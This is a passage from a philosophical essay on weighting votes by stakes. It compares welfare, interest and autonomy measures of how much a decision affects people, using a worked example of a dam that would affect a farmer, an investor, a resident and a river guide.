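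The guide earns $30,000 on the river, and the job on offer pays $40,000. But the guide would find that job only as good as guiding for $22,000. If we use work on the river as the reference, the dam lowers the guide's equivalent income from $30,000 to $22,000, even though it raises their pay by $10,000. The developers say that the guide loses nothing, but they are counting only pay.

Adler and Decancq stress that choosing a reference is a moral choice. The usual argument for using perfect health as the reference is that if everyone were healthy, it would seem fair to compare people by income alone, however important they thought health was. Some economists would instead let the reference differ between people, using each person's own best kind of work or amount of leisure.

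With the same invented figures as before, the equivalent incomes in the dam case might look like this:

| | River stays | Dam | Change in dollars | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $32,000 | $8,000 | 24,000 | 2.00 |
| Investor | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | 200,000 | 0.26 |
| Resident | $20,000 | $22,000 | 2,000 | 0.14 |
| Guide | $30,000 | $22,000 | 8,000 | 0.45 |

The changes in dollars are the same as the four people's willingness to pay, so switching to equivalent income doesn't by itself shrink the investor's stake. But it adds each person's starting point, which makes a correction possible. The last column assumes that every doubling of equivalent income adds the same amount of welfare. The farmer's equivalent income halves twice, while the investor's rises by about a quarter of a doubling, so the farmer's stake is more than seven times the investor's.

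This result depends heavily on how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. If welfare instead rises with the square root of equivalent income, that value falls more slowly, and the investor's stake is still about 7 percent larger than the farmer's. Adler and Decancq say that choosing how to number the levels is a normative judgment about which differences are larger.

### Evidence from gambles

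One way to find the curve is to ask people about gambles. Suppose somebody is indifferent between $16,000 for certain and an even chance of $8,000 or $32,000. If they are neither cautious nor reckless about welfare itself, going from $8,000 to $16,000 must add as much to their welfare as going from $16,000 to $32,000, as the doubling rule implies. Economists call a scale built from such choices a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

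A person's choices between gambles show how changes in their own welfare compare with each other, but not how they compare with changes in someone else's. Adler and Decancq illustrate this with two people whose choices give changes of 2 and 4 units. The second person has twice as much at stake if the units are equal, but the first has 25 times as much if one of their units is worth 50 of the second's, and neither person's choices can show which is right. Adler proposes picking one very good and one very bad set of circumstances, in each of which people seem equally well off whatever their preferences, and setting everyone's scale by those two points.

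The economist Marc Fleurbaey, of Brighouse and Fleurbaey, disputes the use of gambles here. It seems odd that a person's fear of risk should affect how much they gain from something certain. Adler replies that people constantly have to choose under uncertainty, so a theory of welfare should be able to say which gamble is better for them. Adler and Decancq report a study of about 20,000 people in Germany in which the two methods largely agreed about who was worst off. Both methods differed more from income, an objective index and reported life satisfaction than from each other.

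Reported satisfaction is the easiest scale to use, since it takes one survey question, but it is a weak basis for comparing people. An optimist and a pessimist may agree that the pessimist has the better life, while the optimist reports the higher score. In one study that Adler and Decancq cite, the least satisfied people had better health and nicer houses than the people with the lowest equivalent incomes.

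### Priority to the worse off

Even with a perfect scale, someone might favor prioritarian weighting, which counts a given gain in welfare for more when it goes to a person who is badly off. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, the function f applies this weighting if it rises more and more slowly, as the square root does. Suppose one person's welfare would rise from 4 to 9 and another's from 100 to 121. The first gains 5 points and the second gains 21, but the square roots go from 2 to 3 and from 10 to 11, so both people have a stake of 1 and get the same number of votes.

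Prioritarian weighting is separate from adjusting for the diminishing marginal value of money, which means that an extra $1,000 adds less to the investor's welfare than to the farmer's. That adjustment concerns how much each person benefits. Prioritarian weighting gives even an equal gain in welfare less weight when the investor gets it, as a matter of justice. Both reduce the investor's votes, so anyone who applies both should do so knowingly.

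The prioritarian measure also requires somebody to decide what sort of life counts as zero. Adding 100 to everybody's score leaves ordinary differences the same but changes prioritarian ones. The two people above would go from 104 to 109 and from 200 to 221, and their stakes would be about 0.24 and 0.72 instead of equal.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept these complications because they want democracy and justice to work together. They argue that if stakes are defined without regard to justice, voting by stakes will sometimes make society less just. They acknowledge that giving the poor more power may seem odd, but note that older voting systems gave more power to the rich. They leave open whether giving the poor more power would be a good remedy for the inequality of existing societies.

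### Angell and Huseby's objections

One of Angell and Huseby's objections concerns the badly off voter with a mistaken idea of justice. They add that if this voter helps elect a president who makes the voter poorer, the voter gets more weight at the next election and is more likely to get the same president again. Officials could prevent this only by checking how people planned to vote before handing out the weights.

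The theorem doesn't require people to vote for justice, only for what is good for them. But the voter in the example fails to do even that, so the objection stands. How serious it is depends on how often people misjudge their interests, and they can make the same kind of mistake when votes are equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect public deliberation to correct some factual errors. They add that a person's interests depend partly on what that person considers important, which leaves less room for officials to call a vote mistaken. Neither point rules out the spiral that Angell and Huseby describe, and extra weight would make it worse.

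They next object that the weights presuppose a theory of justice on which people disagree. If everyone agreed, there would be little left to vote on, since justice is one of the main things citizens vote about. Building one theory into a voting system therefore takes a decision away from citizens, including those who agree with that theory.

Any way of weighting votes has to take some position on justice. Even adding up welfare without f takes the view that a point counts the same whoever gets it. Angell and Huseby also take a position when they say that a billionaire wouldn't outvote a small group of poor people defending their way of life, because autonomy matters more for those who have little of it. They deny that this is a theory of distributive justice, but it gives priority to the worse off, which many voters would reject. Their objection is strongest against a steep f, which commits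 the voting system to a more controversial view than a gentle one does.

Finally, Angell and Huseby object that a person whom a decision barely affects could get a large stake just by being badly off. In their example, A's life plans depend on the decision and B's hardly do, but A is exactly as well off as justice requires and B is slightly worse off. They conclude that B would have the larger stake.

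The formula gives a different answer. Suppose B's welfare would rise from 4 to 4.41 and A's from 100 to 121. The square roots go from 2 to 2.1 and from 10 to 11, so B's stake is 0.1 and A's is 1. B's poverty gives B's gain more weight, but the gain is so small that B's stake is still lower than A's. The critics misread Brighouse and Fleurbaey here by again measuring from a baseline of justice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that stakes are "measured by the impact of decisions on individual advantage".

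The objection still holds in a weaker form. If the stake is calculated using the square root of welfare, a rise from 0 to 0.01 gives a stake of 0.1, the same as a rise of about 2 points for someone at 100. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any finite degree of priority, and with enough of it, B would outvote A. A prioritarian weight therefore mixes how much a decision affects someone with how urgent their claim is. It would be clearer to measure the stake as a plain difference in welfare, then apply any priority in a separate, explicit step.

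### Expensive tastes

A person with expensive tastes needs costly things to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Kaplow (2020), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, traces the role of such people in several theories of how to share resources, including Ronald Dworkin's case for equalising resources rather than welfare.

Suppose a town votes on a champagne tax to pay for a bus service. If we measure stakes by satisfaction, a resident who has cultivated a taste for champagne and would be miserable without it might have more at stake than a neighbour who needs the bus to get to work. Equivalent income gives a more sensible answer. If the tax would add $500 a year to the resident's usual champagne bill, their loss is worth at most $500 a year, because that sum would let them drink exactly as before.

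Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca compare having many interests to having an expensive taste for voting power. Angell and Huseby answer that voting power isn't scarce across decisions, since giving one person a say in a matter that affects no one else takes none away from the others. This is a fair answer about separate decisions, but in the champagne vote every extra vote for the drinker reduces the neighbour's share, so the measure still needs a rule for how much the taste should count.

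### Adapted preferences

People who have had few opportunities may learn not to want more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and can either stay or work outside as a cook or a gardener. He knows nothing of the other lives and chooses to stay, though he might do better outside. If his stake depended on his present preferences, it could be tiny, because he sees little to gain from leaving.

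This is a serious fault in a measure of stakes, because the measure would give the least influence to people who have learned from deprivation to expect little. An objective list avoids this fault by counting the opportunities themselves. Another remedy is to correct preferences for missing information, but then someone has to guess what the orphan would want if he knew more.

Extra votes may not help him either, because he would use them to stay. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raise the same difficulty about women who support decisions that keep them subordinate, but do not solve it.

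### People who gain unusually much

Suppose one option would raise one person's welfare from 100 to 10,000, while the alternative would raise the welfare of each of a hundred others from 100 to 121. The one person would gain 9,900 points and the others 2,100 in total, so the one person wins if votes are proportional to welfare gains. A prioritarian weighting that takes the square root of each welfare level reduces the one person's stake to 90 and the others' combined stake to 100, so the others win. But the weighting limits this person's influence only because they end up so well off. It would increase the weight of an equally sensitive person who started out in misery.

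Equivalent income handles the problem differently because it depends on what trades people would make, not on how strongly they feel. Two people who would make all the same trades get the same score, even if one claims to feel everything a hundred times more intensely. This protects the vote from exaggeration, but it also ignores any real difference in intensity.

Another response is to stipulate a common scale for everyone. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* treats comparing welfare between people as a political choice. On this view, one person, one vote is the choice to assume that everyone is equally sensitive. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-Making* makes a related proposal, which is to rescale welfare so that a little more power is worth the same to each person.

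The scale has to cover more than the two options being voted on. If each person's scores for the dam ran from 0 for the worse option to 100 for the better one, all four people would have a stake of 100, and the vote would be tied again. A scale that runs from a terrible life to an excellent one keeps the farmer's loss larger than the investor's gain and limits how much any one person can have at stake.

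### The four people ranked

The invented figures for the dam give these shares of the total stake, in percent:

| | Farmer | Investor | Resident | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 10 | 85 | 1 | 3 |
| QALYs | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Equivalent income, in doublings | 70 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| The same, with square-root priority | 74 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

(The last row counts an equivalent income of $1,000 as zero welfare.)

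Equivalent income, measured in doublings, is the best of these scales for the dam decision, because it covers work and home as well as money and health, and takes the investor's wealth into account. It ranks the farmer first, then the guide, then the investor and then the resident. Giving priority to the worse off keeps that order but brings the resident almost level with the investor.

The farmer would still rank first unless the curve for money were much gentler. The guide's second place is less secure, because it depends on the guide's preference for the river over better pay. If welfare is pleasant experience and the new job is enjoyable, the guide may have little at stake, or may even gain from the dam.

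## Measuring stakes by interests

An interest is something that matters for a person whether or not they currently want it or feel its effect. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg ties interests to stakes by saying that people have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on what happens to it. An interest-based measure therefore covers the things a person has a stake in, such as their home, health and livelihood, and how the decision affects each.

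Some interests are in things that almost any life needs, such as health and enough money. A smoker who doesn't care about their health still has an interest in it. Other interests come from a person's own lasting goals, such as writing a book, raising a family or building a dream house. These depend on what the person wants, so if the farmer permanently stopped caring about farming, they would lose that interest. But a strong desire isn't enough to create an interest. Most football fans badly want their team to win, but if it doesn't, they lose only their good mood, unless they have bet on the match. Feinberg requires a deep and stable want that the person can reasonably hope to fulfil and can do something about.

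By this test, the poet in the capital who hates the dam has no interest in the decision. A campaigner who has spent twenty years protecting the river does have one, because advancing a cause can be a life's goal. So do the farmer's parents, since Feinberg thinks that people who love someone have a stake in how that person's life goes. This makes it awkward to allocate votes by stakes, because if the farmer's loss also counts as a loss to every loving relative, losing the same farm carries more weight in the vote when the farmer has a large family than when the farmer has none.

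### How interests differ from welfare

Feinberg imagines that hundreds of people in a remote part of the country come to despise him because of a libel he never hears about. He thinks this harms his interest in having a good name. A hedonist would say that Feinberg had no stake in whether someone spread the libel, because it never affected his experience. But a desire theorist could agree with Feinberg, so the example separates interests from welfare only as hedonists understand it.

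A more general difference is that a welfare score combines everything in a person's life into one total. Suppose a city plans to move a tenant from a damp flat near friends to a dry flat across town. The tenant's health would improve but their friendships would suffer, so their life might go just as well overall. A welfare-based measure would then give the tenant no stake in the move, while an interest-based measure can give them a large one because the move affects two important interests. The interest-based result seems right, since it would be odd to tell someone losing their neighbourhood that the decision doesn't affect them.

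### Three inputs

Angell and Huseby say that measuring how much a decision affects someone requires knowing how many of the person's interests it affects, how important each one is to that person, and how far it affects each. The person's share of everybody's total again sets their voting weight. Angell and Huseby mention these inputs only to set the complexity aside, and give no formula for combining them. The obvious formula is to multiply the importance of each interest by how far the decision affects it, and add up the results.

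With invented scores, where importance runs from 0 to 10 and extent from 0 to 1, the dam case looks like this:

| | Interests (importance × extent) | Stake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Home 10 × 1, livelihood 8 × 1, ties with neighbours 4 × 0.5 | 20 | 50% |
| Investor | Wealth 4 × 0.5 | 2 | 5% |
| Resident | Affordable water 8 × 0.5, safety 10 × 0.2 | 6 | 15% |
| Guide | Chosen work 10 × 1, income 5 × 0.4 | 12 | 30% |

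The farmer comes first and the guide second, as they did with equivalent income, but the resident now ranks above the investor.

Angell and Huseby also consider basing weights only on how people rank by the size of a decision's effect on them. The farmer might then have four votes, the guide three, the resident two and the investor one. This needs much less information, but the farmer would have only twice the resident's weight, and would still have four votes if the farmer's loss were far smaller but remained the largest. They prefer strict proportion because it is closer to the logic of the all-affected principle.

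But strict proportion depends on the scores, and most of these could easily have been different. The number of interests depends on how finely someone divides them. The investor's lawyer might replace "wealth" with a retirement, a daughter's education, a holiday home and a charitable foundation, at 2 points each. The investor's stake would rise from 2 to 8 and their share from 5 to 17 percent, although the dam would pay them the same amount. The remedy is to divide the original 2 points among the four purposes, but then the number of interests no longer affects the stake.

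Angell and Huseby score an interest's importance by how intensely the person holds it. This gives people a reason to exaggerate, and it also brings back the problem of adapted preferences. The orphan in the monastery has an interest in education whether or not he wants it, but if he holds it weakly, it will add little to his stake. A common scale of importance would avoid both problems, but it would mean overruling a guide who says that the river matters more to them than a job does to most people.

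As for extent, it isn't clear how far a small risk of dam failure affects the resident's safety. The table uses 0.2, but someone who used the probability of death, say one in a thousand, would get a safety score of 0.01 instead of 2. Multiplying by extent also assumes that losing half a livelihood is half as bad as losing all of it, which is wrong if the remaining half isn't enough to live on.

Finally, a person's gains and losses can either be added together or cancel out. The table adds them, so the resident's 4 points of cheaper water and 2 points of danger make a stake of 6 rather than 2. Adding them fits the case of the tenant, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem then no longer applies, because it requires a person's weight to equal their net gain or loss. If the only other voter stood to lose 5 points from the dam, the resident would outvote them by 6 to 5 for a net gain of 2. So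 people who weight votes to get good outcomes should let gains and losses cancel. Those who, like Angell and Huseby, weight votes because people should have a say in changes to their own lives have a reason to add them.

### Which interests count

Theorists disagree about which interests should count toward a person's stakes. Fung and Gray describe views ranging from counting any interest to counting only those that are especially important or that justice protects.

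If any interest counts, nobody has to choose which interests matter. But people then have a claim to a say when, for example, a crowd keeps them from seeing a new film. Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms can create a right to participate. On that view, the investor may have no stake in the dam, because leaving the river alone would only deny them a gain. Distinguishing harms from missed gains requires a baseline such as the status quo, because in a direct comparison of the two options a missed gain is a loss.

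Christiano (2024), in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, would give people a say in proportion to their legitimate stakes. He thinks well-being is objective, but people disagree about what is good for them and are often unsure. He would therefore measure stakes by generic interests such as health, friendship, resources and education, and people could use the power they receive to explore their particular interests. He also treats some interests as protected, meaning that a person may pursue them without anyone else's permission. Choosing a spouse is one, so the rejected suitors in Nozick's example get no say even though they have a great deal at stake. This is more accurate than a measure on which the suitors have nothing to lose.

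Warren counts only what he calls essential interests. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), he divides these into self-development, which means developing one's capabilities, and self-determination, which means governing one's own life and helping to govern what people do together. Food, shelter, education and security matter a great deal for these interests, while the new film hardly matters. He argues that the more a decision affects people's essential interests, the stronger their claim to be included in it.

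Warren finds the case for proportional votes compelling as a matter of justice but doubts that the public could ever accept them. Citizens see an equal vote as recognition of their equal worth, and would see extra votes for some as creating classes of citizen. He also expects that people would stop supporting schools and health care if they paid for them but lost influence over them. He would keep votes equal and give those with more at stake other channels of influence, such as parent-teacher associations, or the group through which a health authority in British Columbia hears from people with complex diabetes. Equal rights already give those with more at stake somewhat more influence, since people tend to speak up and organise when a decision threatens something they need.

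*The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (Gould 2024) gives the narrowest list. Gould is concerned mainly with outsiders, such as people in poor countries whose lives depend on the rules of global trade. She argues that they should have input, which can range from a hearing to full participation, if a decision seriously affects their ability to realise their human rights, above all their basic ones. Basic rights secure the conditions for any human activity, while the others secure the conditions for flourishing over time. Members of a state or a firm have equal rights to participate for a different reason, because they are engaged in a common activity.

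Neither Warren nor Gould proposes to calculate voting weights, but their lists give quite different results with the scores for the dam. The shares, in percent, are:

| Interests that count | Farmer | Investor | Resident | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, or any legitimate one | 50 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Essential | 56 | 0 | 17 | 28 |
| Basic | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The second row leaves out the investor's extra wealth and the guide's extra income. The third row also leaves out the farmer's ties with neighbours and the guide's chosen work, on the assumption that any decent job would meet the guide's basic interests.

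The narrower lists have the advantage of explaining why being affected should matter. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy often leave unclear what is supposed to be wrong with being affected by other people's decisions. Gould can answer that the decision may take away something a human life requires. Someone who counts every interest has no such answer, because affecting other people is often not wrong. For example, a new bakery may do nothing wrong by drawing customers away from an old one.

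### Offensive interests

A neighbour might have spent years trying to ruin the farmer. The neighbour's goal is stable and within reach, so it passes Feinberg's test for an interest. Feinberg would not rule it out for being wicked, since he insists that a bad person can be well off and that being good is different from having one's interests met. Without a further rule, the neighbour would gain votes in proportion to how much they want to ruin the farmer.

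Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle includes a moral filter to exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. They don't argue for the filter or describe how it would work. The simplest filter removes the offensive interest from the sum and keeps the person's other interests. If the dam would also flood the neighbour's own pasture, the neighbour's interest in the pasture still counts.

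Interests in other people's private lives should also be filtered out, even when they involve no wish to harm anyone. A fundamentalist's distress at the neighbours' relationships may be a real loss of well-being, but it should give no power over the neighbours' lives. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius concludes from such cases that giving people a say according to how much a decision affects them may require a different index from the one used for welfare.

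It is harder to say how much more a filter should remove. The farmer is a tenant, and the landowner might say that nobody has a legitimate interest in staying on someone else's land. A labour activist might say that a factory owner has no legitimate interest in keeping wages low. A filter that removed every interest in conflict with justice would settle these disputes before the vote, and so would face the objection that Angell and Huseby raise against prioritarian weights. A narrow filter, which excludes only interests in other people's suffering or private choices, leaves such disputes to the voters, but it will also give some people votes for interests they ought not to have.

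### Thresholds and degrees

Some versions of the interest-based measure use a threshold, giving the same say to everyone who has a basic interest affected by the decision. In 1920 the socialist writer G. D. H. Cole, whom Lagerspetz quotes, proposed giving each person "as many votes as interests", with a single vote on each. Other versions, such as Angell and Huseby's, give people more influence the more a decision affects their interests. A threshold is easier to apply because nobody has to judge how much more one person has at stake than another.

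The two versions give different results when many small interests oppose a vital one. Suppose the dam saves each of 1,000 households a little on its electricity bill, which adds 0.1 to each household's stake. Weighting votes by the size of each stake lets the households outvote the farmer by 100 to 20. If only people with a basic interest at stake can vote, the farmer decides alone, even against a million households.

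The threshold gives the more attractive answer here, but it looks much worse with different numbers. If each household stood to lose 4 points by keeping the river, and a basic interest started at 5, the farmer would still decide alone, even though the households would lose 4,000 points in total. It can also be hard to tell which interests are small. Christiano discusses a firm that moves shoe production to a poor country, where the workers' interest in a decent wage seems far more important than the customers' interest in lower prices. But he points out that some of the customers are poor and may have quite a lot at stake in the price of shoes.

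Some moral philosophers take a middle position on the similar question of whether many minor harms can ever outweigh one grave harm. They ignore any harm that is too small compared with the gravest harm on the other side, and add up the rest. If the cut-off is a tenth of the farmer's 20 points, the households that would save 0.1 points are ignored, while those that would lose 4 count in full. This seems better than either pure version, but it still has a sharp cut-off, so a loss of 1.9 points would count for nothing however many people suffered it. It also conflicts with the aim of choosing the option with the highest total.

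The measure can give rich people too large a stake if it adds up their holdings one by one. Suppose an owner has thirty shops, flats and blocks of shares in the valley, and each adds 1 point to their stake. The owner's total is 30, compared with 20 for a farmer who would lose everything. Angell and Huseby expect the strength of other people's interests to keep the rich from dominating, but nobody can rely on that if holdings are counted this way.

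It is more sensible to treat the holdings as one interest in wealth and ask how much the decision affects it. Christiano gives a reason why the effect may be small. A person with few resources has more at stake in a particular transaction because they have less to fall back on if it fails. In a free market, this also tends to give them less power, since the side that needs the deal less can more easily walk away. Counting what people have to fall back on would therefore give the farmer votes for the same reason that the farmer is weak in a negotiation with the investor.

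A threshold that counts only basic interests excludes the thirty holdings altogether, but the owner's stake still depends on how the basic interest is described. Suppose the owner has three houses, one of them in the valley. If the basic interest is in keeping one's home, the owner may have as strong a claim as the farmer, but if it is in having somewhere decent to live, the dam doesn't affect the owner's interest.

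Rich people can also buy new interests. Feinberg imagines a gambler who bets $50,000 that a sick man will recover, and so acquires an interest in the man's health. Anybody could similarly bet on the dam a week before the vote and claim a larger stake. Ignoring interests that people acquire after the dam is proposed would stop this, but investors could still gradually gain a say in more places.

### The power of the list-maker

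The guide has 30 percent of the votes under one list of interests and none under another, although nothing about the guide or the river has changed. The people who write the list therefore decide much of the outcome. Gould notes that someone has to decide whom a decision affects, someone has to decide who makes that choice, and so on without end. She expects that in practice this will give an opportunity to those who already have power.

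Lagerspetz reports a related argument by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that people accept majority rule because it is mechanical. A procedure that required judgments about the merits would reproduce the disagreement they wanted to resolve. Lagerspetz adds that states largely create and shape people's interests, so nobody can list them independently of politics. For example, how much the farmer has to lose depends partly on tenancy law. If the landowner could evict the farmer next year anyway, the farmer would lose less to the dam.

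A partial reply is to use a list of interests written for some other purpose. Developers can't easily tailor the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to suit a dam, and general interests like health and education are less controversial than detailed ones. But such lists are vague on the points in dispute. The developers and the guide could both cite the declaration's right to "just and favourable conditions of work" in their favour.

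Another reply is to let people speak for themselves. Gould thinks decision makers have to hear from the distant people a policy affects, and that it isn't enough to imagine the effects or even to commission an assessment of the policy's effect on human rights. *Proportionality in its place* goes further and proposes leaving the weighing to each citizen, so that no single list controls the result. This divides the list-maker's power among citizens, but the farmer then depends on other citizens to judge the farm fairly.

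The regress is less serious than it looks, because a region could adopt a list by an ordinary equal vote before anyone knew which decisions it would apply to. This would make it harder for either side to choose the list that favours it, though it wouldn't make the list correct. The critics also already accept equal votes as a fair way to settle disagreements.

Calculating the shares with several lists of interests also helps show which results stay the same. In the dam case, the farmer has at least half the votes on every list, so the region can give the farmer the largest say without first agreeing on a theory of interests. The guide's share varies between lists, depending almost entirely on whether choosing one's own work counts as a basic interest.

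## Measuring stakes by autonomy

Autonomy is one of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's grounds for proportional power, but it can also serve as the measure of stakes. A decision can help or wreck the plans a person is carrying out. It can also change the range of worthwhile options they would have if they wanted different plans. These effects need separate measures, a plan measure and an options measure, because the same decision can help a person's plans while narrowing their options, or the reverse.

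Both measures draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his account, an autonomous person has the mental abilities to form and judge plans, an adequate range of options to choose from, and the freedom to pursue their choices without interference. The plan measure concerns interference, and the options measure concerns the range of options.

### The life plan principle

*A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights* (Angell 2019) uses Raz's account to settle who should have a vote. Under this principle, a person is entitled to take part in the decisions of a polity, such as a state, if and only if those decisions will actually affect her actual, central and autonomously chosen life plans, or will "prevent her from developing or revising plans of that kind".

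A plan is actual if the person is committed to it when the polity decides. Raz sets aside merely possible plans because losing an option is much worse for people who have already committed to it. If a college closes its course in boat-building, the students halfway through lose the life they chose, while a school-leaver who might have enrolled can choose something else. A plan is central if it organizes many of a person's other choices and makes their life feel like their own. Getting an education usually qualifies, while eating a particular brand of ice cream doesn't. A central plan needn't last a lifetime. Someone who changes career overnight gets a say in decisions that affect the new career, and may lose their say in decisions that affect only the old one.

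Angell designed the principle to solve a problem about tourists and small children. Most democratic theorists don't want to give either group a vote, but the all-affected and all-subjected principles both seem to. Angell's example is Donald, an American on vacation in Cancún. Mexican rules on bars and beaches affect his interests, and Mexican law binds him while he is there. The fact that he will soon leave doesn't justify excluding him from every vote, because some decisions are short-lived too. If a referendum settled the laws for the next three weeks, and Donald stayed for all three, those laws would bind him for as long as they bound any Mexican. Giving people more votes the longer a law will bind them would also have the odd result that women get more votes than men, because women live longer on average.

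The life plan principle excludes Donald because none of his central plans depends on the bars in Cancún. Similarly, if Norway closed its borders to travelers, most visitors could go somewhere else without changing their lives. But a German who keeps returning to the Lofoten islands, for longer each time, may eventually have a life divided between two countries and a claim to vote in both. The principle therefore excludes only typical tourists. A pilgrim who has saved for twenty years for a single visit would presumably have a claim to a say in the border rules.

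In another of Angell's examples, four-year-old Louise wants to drive a car and earn the money to buy one, but the law forbids both. She has no vote on these laws because she can't yet reflect critically on what she wants, so she has no autonomously chosen plans for the laws to affect. Angell would let ten-year-olds vote on some questions if they turn out to be autonomous enough.

It is better to separate having a stake from being able to use a vote. Suppose the state is deciding whether to close the only school Louise could attend. Closing it might prevent her from ever developing plans of her own, so by the second half of the principle she should take part in the decision at the age of four. She has a large stake in the school, but a trustee could use her share of power for her, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose for children.

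The principle only determines who gets a vote, and Angell takes no position on whether some votes should weigh more than others. To measure a person's stakes by their plans, someone would have to judge how central each plan is to that person and how much further they could get with it under one option than another.

### Three people and three decisions

Set out in full, the case of three voters that Angell and Huseby use to argue for weighted votes looks like this, with 10 points for a large effect and 1 for a small one:

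| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (10) | No (1) | No (1) |
| B | No (1) | Yes (10) | No (1) |
| C | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (10) |
| Result with equal votes | Fails, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
| Result with weighted votes | Passes, 10 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 2 |

A person's control over their life depends on winning the decisions that matter most to it, so it may increase even as they win fewer decisions. With equal votes, A wins on Y and Z but loses on X, the decision that shapes A's life. With weighted votes, A wins only on X, but gets 10 points instead of 2. B and C also win fewer decisions with weighted votes and get 10 points instead of 2.

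The case works so well because each person has one large stake, and no two large stakes are in the same decision. If A and B each had 10 points at stake in X, on opposite sides, one of them would lose something vital whatever the weights. Angell and Huseby admit that many real cases won't work out this well, but they claim that, compared with other ways of weighting votes, proportional weights always improve people's chances of getting their way on whatever affects them most.

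The case supports giving more votes to people with more at stake, but it doesn't show that votes should be exactly proportional to stakes. Suppose the small effects score 6 instead of 1. With proportional weights, every proposal fails again, by 12 to 10. If officials squared each stake to get the weights, every proposal would pass by 100 to 72, and each person would win the decision that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby can't settle which weights to use by choosing those that produce the most autonomy, because they reject maximizing it. They think that doing so could justify taking the vote away from some people to give others more control, which would be incompatible with equal moral worth.

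### The farmer and the guide

In the dam case, suppose we give each person two scores from 0 to 10, one for how far they can carry out their central plans and one for how good a range of lives they have to choose from. The scores are again invented, and they leave out the small risk that the dam fails.

| | Plans, river stays | Plans, dam | Stake in plans | Options, river stays | Options, dam | Stake in options |
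|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Investor | 9 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Guide | 9 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

On the plan measure, the farmer has 53 percent of the total stake and the guide has 47 percent. On the options measure, the farmer has 71 percent, and the guide and the resident have 14 percent each. The guide's share is smaller on the options measure because guiding is only one of the lives the guide could lead, and the better-paid job brings money that makes others possible. The dam therefore wrecks the guide's plans but slightly widens the guide's options. The investor has no stake on either measure, because someone with $1 million a year can already do nearly everything that more money would allow.

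Compensation widens the difference between the two measures. If the region gave the farmer a similar farm in the next valley, the farmer's options might return to 6, and the farmer would then have no stake on the options measure. Whether the new farm would preserve the farmer's plan depends on whether the plan was to farm, or to farm this land among these neighbours. The developers have a strong incentive to describe the plan broadly, so it would be wise to ask the farmer what it was.

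The autonomy and welfare measures differ most on the guide. The guide had only 16 percent of the total stake when measured in doublings of equivalent income, and a hedonist might put it lower. Under the plan measure, the guide's eventual happiness doesn't matter, and the stake is large because other people may end the way of life the guide chose.

These measures could also give different results for the farmer if the facts were different. Suppose the farmer took over the tenancy at sixteen because there was nothing else to do, and has hated it ever since. The farmer lacked an adequate range of options and so never chose farming autonomously, which means that flooding the farm would not interfere with any plan that counts. But if compensation paid for a fresh start, the farmer's life would go much better and the farmer would have far more options. The farmer would therefore have a large stake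 when it is measured by welfare or options, but no stake when it is measured by plans.

This is a serious fault in the plan measure, because the people who have had the least freedom have the fewest plans that count. The options measure corrects this fault. It also gives the orphan in the monastery a large stake in the state's decision whether to offer him an education, even though he doesn't want to leave.

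But neither measure includes suffering that leaves a person's plans and options largely unchanged. If fumes from a factory gave the resident severe headaches for a month but no lasting illness, the resident's plans and options might be much the same afterwards, yet the resident plainly had something at stake. Small children and animals can also suffer, even though they have no plans. So people have more at stake than their autonomy, even if autonomy is the main reason to give them a say.

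### Plans that earn too much or too little

If stakes depend on plans, people with ambitious plans may get more say than people with modest ones. Angell considers a superrich traveler whose plans depend on the laws of many countries, and who could therefore vote in all of them. Angell replies that the rival principles would also give the traveler these votes, and if anything more, because each country's laws bind the traveler and could affect the traveler's interests. Angell also thinks that a principle about who should vote needn't correct an unjust distribution of wealth, because people can weigh democracy against justice when the two conflict.

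If votes are weighted, another remedy is to score plans by how central they are to a person's life instead of by their size. A developer who wants to build forty resorts would then have no more at stake in the whole project than a tenant has in keeping one farm, and much less at stake in any single resort.

Fragile plans are harder to deal with. Suppose one guide would happily work on another river, while another has vowed to work only on this one. The dam ruins the inflexible guide's plan and barely disturbs the flexible guide's, so under the plan measure the inflexible guide has higher stakes because of a refusal to adapt. Under the options measure, the two guides have equal stakes, since they have the same alternatives. But officials who used it to discount the inflexible guide's plan would be telling that guide what sort of life to want. Taking people's own plans seriously may require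 accepting some reward for inflexibility.

Angell adds, as a rule of thumb, that how people choose their plans matters, not what the plans are. Under this rule, the neighbour who has spent years trying to ruin the farmer would qualify for a vote. The plan measure therefore needs a moral filter as much as an interest-based measure does.

People without settled plans have the opposite problem. Angell answers that an overnight eviction could upset the plans of even someone who plans only six months ahead, so they should have a say in tenancy law. This justifies giving drifters a vote, but if votes are weighted, they would still have less influence than people with more elaborate plans. The options measure treats them better. A nineteen-year-old who hasn't settled on anything may lose more if the local college closes than anyone with an established career, which is one argument for giving young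 people more weight.

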